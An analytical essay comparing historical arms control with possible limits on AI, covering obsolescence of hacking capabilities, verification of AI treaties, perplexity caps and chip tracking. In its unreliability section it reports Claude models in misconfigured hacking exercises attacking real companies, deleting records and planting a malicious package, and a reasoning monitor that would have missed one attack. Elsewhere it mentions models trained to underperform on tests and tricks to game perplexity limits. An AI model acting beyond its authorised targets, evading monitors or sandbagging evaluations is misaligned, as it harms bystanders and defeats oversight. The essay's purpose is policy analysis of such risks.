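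It is hard to tell in hindsight whether a weapon was given up out of restraint or because it held little promise, since cancelling a project stops the work that would have shown how useful the weapon was. Suppose one government cancels a missile because it would poison farmland along its path, and another cancels one because it would rarely hit its target. Fifty years later, only some drawings and perhaps a test report remain of either. A historian who assumes that states build whatever is useful will conclude that neither missile was any good. Maas rightly objects that this assumes what the historian is trying to find out. But a researcher collecting examples of restraint can make the opposite mistake and count both missiles as restraint.

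Officials' later explanations do not settle why a weapon was given up either, since officials may prefer to describe a thrifty decision as a principled one. Documents from before the decision are more useful. For Pluto, they include a congressional report that the military had no requirement for the missile, so Pluto belongs with the obsolete weapons.

The conditions that Maas thinks favoured restraint include public aversion, control by a single institution, and a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Such a path also makes a technology less promising, so it is even harder to tell whether a government dropped it out of restraint or because it expected little from it. Maas thinks AI mostly lacks these features. He is probably right that there has been more restraint than people remember, but we can't tell how much more from a list that mixes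 the two kinds of case.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why rivals so rarely limit weapons when both would be better off doing so. In their theory, an agreement requires that each side have a good enough chance of catching the other if it cheats. But the monitoring must not reveal so much else that the side doing it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

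In the earlier two-period example, a 67% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the rival always responds. If satellites and spies already provide a 75% chance, the two sides need no inspectors. If they provide only 30%, inspectors have to make up the difference. A state that can safely admit inspectors until the chance of detection reaches 80% can make an agreement at any level between 67% and 80%. But if inspections make it too vulnerable once that chance reaches 50%, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they go on arming.

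Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone could therefore have helped his enemies remove him. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings.

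Between the world wars, France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspectors. Britain refused to allow inspectors, partly because they would have found that its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The powers could agree to limit warships because they could count them without inspectors.

The United States had the same difficulty in the INF talks. It first proposed that inspectors could go anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed after the United States narrowed its request to one missile plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

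The theory works well for bargains between rivals. It explains less about the mine treaty, most of whose members joined for reasons other than one another's mines, or about the biological convention, which the United States signed without much concern about whether the Soviet Union would cheat. It is also better at explaining why agreements fail to start than why they end. Japan left the naval treaties over its ratio, the United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences, and five countries left the mine treaty because they feared Russia, so none of them left because inspectors had seen too much.

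Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement matters only if both sides are open to a deal, and finds that today they are not. Coe and Vaynman's model largely assumes that both sides are open to one, because a deal with good enough monitoring saves them the cost of arming. They add that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. But its rival would then have to accept inferiority in writing, and Japan's navy was not willing to do that for long.

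In her later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make agreements more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a new leader or unrest in the rival country lowers that to 50%, an agreement with intrusive inspections may be worth the risk. When President Reagan met his advisers in September 1987 to discuss the INF Treaty, they were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The pledges of 1991 also followed an upheaval, but they had no inspections. They fall outside her argument because she covers only formal agreements.

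### Scharre and Lamberth's factors for success

Scharre and Lamberth offer a longer list of conditions, building on earlier ones by Crootof and another law scholar, Sean Watts. They think governments are more likely to want an agreement when a weapon's military value is low compared with its "perceived horribleness". This covers cruel injuries, but also harm to civilians and the danger of provoking a war or an arms race. Whether the agreement then works depends on four practical conditions:

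- The rule is clear, and preferably simple.
- Armed forces are able to obey it.
- Each country can tell whether the others are obeying it.
- Only a few countries have to agree.

A rule can be harder to obey than its drafters expect. Treaties signed between the world wars required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was vulnerable even to a lightly armed ship, and it had no room to take the crew aboard. In the Second World War, all sides eventually ignored the rule. Restraint can also end by accident. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing cities early in that war, until German aircraft strayed off course in August 1940 and bombed London by mistake.

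Legal status seems to matter much less than the fear that a rival will respond in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union both cancelled anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s without a formal agreement.

These factors fit the table fairly well, but Scharre and Lamberth drew them from many of the same cases. The list is also flexible enough to explain almost any result. They attribute the INF Treaty's success to its small number of parties, despite its complicated rules, and the mine ban's to its simple headline rule, even though it needed many countries. Since they do not say how much each factor counts, the list is more useful as a checklist for negotiators than for predicting outcomes.

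They also say that the ABM and INF treaties collapsed because power had spread to more countries. That explanation fits the INF Treaty, which China never joined, but not the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, when no other country was close to it in strength.

### What the Uppsala counts add

A count of agreements relies less on hand-picked examples than case studies do. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body checks compliance. In the next, members report on themselves, and in a third they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50, have no oversight at all. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none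 in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

Some agreements without formal oversight can still be checked, as the naval treaties show. The 40% figure also depends on what counts as an agreement. Vaynman finds about 225 since 1713. If those include all 128 in the Uppsala count, the share without formal oversight could be anywhere from 23% to 66%, depending on how many of the others have it. The Uppsala researchers did this work in a two-day event, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists papers introducing the database as forthcoming.

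The drop from 17 to none is too large for definitions alone to explain, but its cause is less clear. Wan, Tefera and colleagues say that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary in their model. Timing may also explain part of the drop. Negotiators had been working since the 1980s on some of the main agreements of the 1990s, including START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so governments had fewer drafts ready to sign in the following decade.

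*Trust but Quantify*, by another team at the same event (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. The START treaty of 1991 scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19 and the Antarctic Treaty 17. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. The team thinks politics explains the exceptions to this pattern better than danger does, since the United States and the Soviet Union could each demand as much access as they gave. The Antarctic Treaty's score seems too low, because the treaty lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time.

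A high score did not make a treaty last. The INF Treaty collapsed, while the Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961. Inspection probably did not cause the collapse. Governments tend to insist on inspectors where they expect the other side to be tempted to cheat, so the treaties with the most inspection tend to cover weapons that states still want.

### How the choice of cases limits the conclusions

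The table includes only weapons that at least some states gave up or agreed not to use. It leaves out machine guns, tanks, submarines and most of the nuclear weapons that nine countries still have. The INF Treaty alone refutes the claim that states never give up useful weapons, but the table cannot show how often they do, or why they give up some and keep others. Most of the abandoned weapons had a substitute, but so do many weapons that armies have kept. To learn whether substitutes matter, a researcher would have to check whether they were more common among the abandoned weapons. Scharre and Lamberth partly correct for this selection by including failures such as the rules on submarines, though these are still cases in which somebody tried to restrain a weapon.

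The cases are also connected. The agreements on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, battlefield nuclear weapons and chemical stockpiles all depended on relations between Washington and Moscow, and the end of the Cold War helped with at least two of them. The campaign against mines made the ban on cluster munitions easier. The eleven cases in the table are therefore much weaker evidence than eleven independent cases would be.

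American decisions are overrepresented too, partly because the United States has opened more of its records than Russia or China. This makes it easier to find out why American officials considered a weapon useless than what Soviet generals thought of theirs. An article in War on the Rocks argues that studying a broader set of countries would show that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

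## Could a dangerous AI capability become obsolete?

States gave up several of these weapons without an agreement, because the weapons were no longer worth their cost. In principle the same could happen to a dangerous AI capability. Hacking is a good example because governments and companies have measured it in some detail. Its value to a state could fall if a stronger model replaced the models that can hack, defenders found a countermeasure, armed forces decided that AI was too unreliable to use, or a safer kind of AI could do the same work.

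### Replacement by a stronger model

AI companies regularly retire old models when newer ones do better work for the same money. But a newer model can usually do what the old one did and more, so capabilities keep growing even as individual models become obsolete.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured this growth in hacking ability by testing how far models can get in taking over simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such network, The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed half the steps on average.

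That network was small and weakly defended. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder one, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The figures below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which it took over Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
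|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Replacing GPT-6 Astra with its successor cut the cost of a break-in by about 60%. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than attacking a well-guarded company because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the lack of defenders does not explain the progress since April, because The Last Ones had no defenders either.

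Models' hacking ability has also repeatedly grown faster than AISI estimated. In November 2025 AISI thought that the length of hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Newer models have since exceeded that rate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

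Old models do not always disappear, either. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can go on using the model indefinitely. Unlike an old battleship, which needs a crew and a dock, a copy of an old model costs almost nothing to keep. In 2025 these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in capability. Even so, a capability that a leading company considers outdated may be reaching more people than ever.

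### Countermeasures

Many cyberattacks depend on flaws in software. If the software's maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw against them. An AI model that finds flaws can therefore help defenders remove those that another AI model would exploit.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in this way. In April 2026 it restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking, and through Project Glasswing it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This was discouraging for Glasswing, because defenders mainly need help finding flaws.

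Later evidence is more encouraging. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

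Repairs help only if people install them, though. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing repairs at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using cheap open-weight models, among other tools, to reach organisations that had neglected basic security.

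David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something on a stranger's network, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its own network risks shutting down its wards.

The countermeasure would also need constant renewal. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the best model can find 80 of them. If the program's maker uses that model first and repairs all 80, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. A year later, a better model can find 15 of the remaining 20. If the attacker gets it first, the earlier repairs do not help against those 15. The maker therefore needs access to each new model no later than attackers get it.

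An army could issue gas masks without making any gas, but a country that relies on AI to find its own software flaws has to keep developing or buying AI that is good at finding them. This is the biggest difference between the two defences. Using AI this way could make hacking less rewarding and still give every government a reason to want the capability.

Other dangerous capabilities may have countermeasures that avoid this problem. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders for parts of dangerous organisms or toxins without using a frontier model, but the screening still has to keep up with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After updates, the software caught about 97% of those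 most likely to work, but that would not stop someone who could keep trying until an order got through.

### Unreliability

Armed forces dislike weapons they cannot control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, calls for realistic testing and for designs that minimise the chance of unintended attacks. Under the AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If AI agents cannot meet these standards, they may be less useful to an army than their test scores suggest.

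In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that would worry a commander. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models then broke into real systems.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. It found a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
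- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model examined the internet at length and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model usually carried on with the attack.
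- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

In military terms, these agents attacked the wrong target, harmed bystanders and misread the evidence. They would also have been hard to supervise, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

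None of this required an AI system with plans of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without an AI system gaining it. By that definition, a commander whose agent attacks the wrong company has lost some control even if the agent was trying to help.

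An army could avoid some of these mistakes by giving better orders. The instructions in the exercises did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Unreliability is mainly a reason not to let agents act alone, and armies can still use AI for work in which a person checks the result before anyone acts on it.

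It may also be temporary. Companies are working on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time.

The earlier two-state game shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI weapon costs 3 and adds a value of 5 when it works as intended, but its owner loses 5 each time it goes wrong. If it goes wrong 80% of the time, its expected value is 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1, which is less than it costs, so the state does not want it. If it goes wrong 30% of the time, its expected value is 3.5, so the state wants it. Anthropic's tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary use. But the example illustrates how alignment research can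 make AI more attractive as a weapon by making it safer for its owner.

Progress on alignment is uneven, so AI's unreliability could continue to deter armies for some time. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software they install. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had also not revealed how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

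States may also underestimate the risk or accept it. In the example, a government that believes the failure rate is 30% when it is 80% will build a weapon it would be better off without. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

States have kept using weapons that went wrong. American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen, and the US Army kept them in service. In 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and hit companies in Russia too. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, which has continued hacking. Unreliability is most likely to deter a state when the damage falls on its own side, and hackers can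 often expect it to fall on others.

### Safer substitutes

A dangerous kind of AI might also lose its value if a safer kind did the same work. Most proposed replacements are either narrow systems, which do one sort of task, or systems that are not agents. An agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer and reacting to the results.

The best-known proposal is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities that took account of every theory still consistent with the evidence, which should make it less likely to be confidently wrong. It would have no goals and take no actions in the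 outside world. Bengio and colleagues think this matters because gaining power or avoiding being switched off may help an agent achieve almost any goal.

Such a system could replace agents where people mainly want to understand something, such as why a drug has side effects, but it would be a poorer substitute where they want something done. According to Constantin, the models in the Zero Energy test formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A system that only answered questions could suggest each experiment, but a person would have to run it and report back, perhaps hundreds of times. The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete systems that only advise.

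People can also remove the human from this loop. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that turned the model into a simple agent by feeding its answers back to it and carrying out the actions it proposed. Someone could presumably do the same with a Scientist AI unless its owner controlled access.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was above a set limit. This seems more likely to be adopted, because it lets people keep their agents. But it would make agents safer without making them obsolete.

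Narrow systems work very well for some jobs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a biologist who needs one has little reason to ask a general model to work it out unaided. But a general agent can use AlphaFold as a tool, so the two do not really compete.

A developer can also try to remove one dangerous skill from a general model, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. The developer hopes the model will stay just as useful for ordinary work.

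Hacking ability may be difficult to remove, though, because it draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working without help. Removing it completely might make the model less useful to everyone else.

Removing part of a dangerous capability from a model could still be worthwhile. Civilian customers do not need a model that can attack networks, so they lose little by choosing one that is worse at it. But an intelligence agency that wants to attack networks would choose a model with the skill left in.

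### Why losing a military use would not be enough

Battleships had no civilian use, so shipyards stopped building them once navies no longer wanted new ones. General AI models write software, help with research and answer questions for paying customers, so companies would keep training better models even if every army decided that AI was useless for hacking.

Those models would probably keep getting better at hacking too, if the skill really is a by-product. A battleship's owner had to pay for the whole ship, but once a company has trained a model for its customers, a government that wants to hack with it pays only the extra cost of doing so. If that cost is close to zero, even a small military benefit makes it worthwhile.

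Poison gas is a closer comparison to AI than battleships are. Armies gave up firing chlorine at each other, but industry still makes millions of tons of it to treat water and make plastics. States might similarly give up some uses of AI, but that would not limit what AI systems can do.

Governments have lost interest in AI before, when it also had few civilian uses. According to Verfassungsblog, in the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. That decision looks much like obsolescence, but it did not last. Researchers kept working on neural networks with much less money, and the approach revived once faster chips and more data made it work. Today AI has a large commercial market, so a loss of military interest would slow it much less.

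### Looking for falling returns

The whole field could still become less attractive if progress became too slow or too expensive to be worth funding. The best public measurements of progress come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The doubling time is about half the seven months that METR first reported in March 2025, whereas it would probably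 be getting longer if returns were falling sharply.

Outside checks mostly support the trend, though not the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

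The time scale can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress look less impressive, but the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago and their time horizons have kept doubling.

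METR also examined progress inside Anthropic. It found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

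Progress looks less impressive on work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These results show that models are still weak at some kinds of work, but a single round of tests cannot show whether they are improving more slowly at that work.

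The strongest evidence against the trend comes from AI companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The gap widened between June and October because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than forecast. Progress on messy work may therefore be slower than METR's tasks suggest, but it has not stopped.

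Steady progress can also hide falling returns if companies have to spend more and more to achieve it. METR's time horizons measure what models can do, not what they cost to train, so a company could keep doubling its models' horizons while getting less for each extra dollar, until investors lost patience. Falling returns are less likely to appear first in hacking, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, and models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers.

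Even if AI progress stopped, existing capabilities would remain. GPT-6.2 Astra could still take over a network like Zero Energy for $168, and the price would probably keep falling as computers improved.

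## Could an agreement restrain AI capabilities?

Governments and companies are unlikely to stop wanting stronger AI, so limiting it would probably take an agreement. In November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on frontier models, and members of Congress have drafted bills that could impose limits. By early December nobody had decided what to measure or who would check it, and China had not agreed to take part.

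### Applying the two-state game

Frontier AI probably has high added value. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

Suppose that building such a system is worth V = 12 to a state and costs C = 3, and that a rival's system does the state harm of L = 20. Each state gains 9 by building, so both build and end up with −11, whereas each would have 0 if neither built. To deter cheating in the two-period example, the chance that a rival detects and responds to a violation must exceed 2(V − C)/L, which is 18/20, or 90%, with these values.

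The threshold falls sharply if a state thinks it might lose control of its own system. If it counts that risk as a loss of 6, its gain from building drops from 9 to 3, and the threshold drops to 6/20, or 30%. Good evidence that AI endangers its owner could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspectors could, but only if both governments believed it. A government that considers the risk imaginary still gains 9 by cheating, and its rival would need a 90% chance of catching it.

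A rival also has to detect the violation in time. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, are growing about tenfold a year, so a country that discovered a secret project after a year might be too far behind to respond.

AI companies face a similar dilemma with one another, but a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory, while no one can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

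### What to limit

The negotiators of 1922 could limit battleships by weight and gun size because both were closely related to fighting power. The main measures an AI agreement could limit are the computing power used in training, scores on capability tests, and perplexity.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and needs many chips to perform the operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a 2025 California law uses the same threshold.

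A cap of 10²⁶ operations now looks too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, and in many cases far fewer. The models below the cap included some that advanced the frontier.

A lower cap would work only for a while, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If their discoveries cut the amount needed to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. At that rate, a treaty would have to cut its cap by two-thirds every year to keep capability from rising. The parties would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and companies have good commercial reasons to hide that.

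Capability tests measure the danger more directly. For example, a rule could forbid a company from using a model that can take over a well-defended network until the company has shown that its safeguards are good enough. But testers can examine a model only after someone has trained it, and by then a thief could steal it. Tests also quickly become too easy, as AISI found with its hardest network. And a developer could train its model to do badly on the test.

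Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If p is always 1/4, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

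Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the model skills such as solving problems and writing code.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures and proposed using them to set common limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" that OpenAI has.

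*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses results from 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and has since fallen by about 14% a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

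Perplexity stayed flat in the years before 2026, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use it as a limit. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made nearly all its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the agreement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

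In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. Among his objections to a limit on loss is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. He expects that a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage. Similarly, when navies could not build battleships after the 1922 naval treaty, they put their money into large cruisers.

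Developers could game the measure without much difficulty. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Suppose a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 0.69. Its developer then trains it to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. The loss rises to 0.82, enough to cancel out about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, yet the model may be almost as useful as before.

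Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out anything its developer had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have honest reasons to divide text into tokens differently or to train the model on something other than predicting the next token.

Research would also continue under the cap. Companies would accumulate better training methods that they could not use at full scale, and a company could catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement or the agreement ended. Japan prepared for the end of the naval treaties in the same way, by designing the battleship Yamato before they expired.

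Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be worth having, because it would buy time and companies could add other limits later. That seems right if the parties state plainly in the agreement that it is incomplete. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, which is a clear advantage. But a limit on perplexity alone might do little, since Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training.

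One proposal is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, rather than limiting AI capabilities directly. Inspectors would not have to measure capabilities, but they would need to know what companies were using their chips for.

### How to verify

Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the neutron detector that inspectors under the INF Treaty used to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by the radiation from their warheads. No instrument can similarly distinguish a banned AI model from a permitted one. Researchers are trying to infer a model's capabilities from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

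Most proposals therefore involve tracking chips. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave the factory and follow them to data centres. Large data centres are easy to find because they need a lot of power and cooling.

The table estimates how large a hidden one would have to be. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. The last column is based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

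| Operations in the training run | H100 chips needed for three months | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | about 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | about 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | about 0.45 megawatts |

A satellite could probably find the first of these, though it might look like any other large data centre. The second would fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips would make all three smaller. The less computing a frontier model needs, the easier it is to hide, so McCandlish's disclosure matters for verification as well as for choosing a cap.

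Inspectors also need to know what happens inside the data centres they have found. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors could repeat parts of the training and check the results against the record.

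Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a company used 10% of its chips for a secret run and inspectors checked 11 at random, they would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of those chips. Checking 22 would raise the chance to 90%, roughly what the example with V = 12 requires. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about. If there were a 30% chance that the company was using an undeclared site, checking 22 chips would catch it only about 63% of the time.

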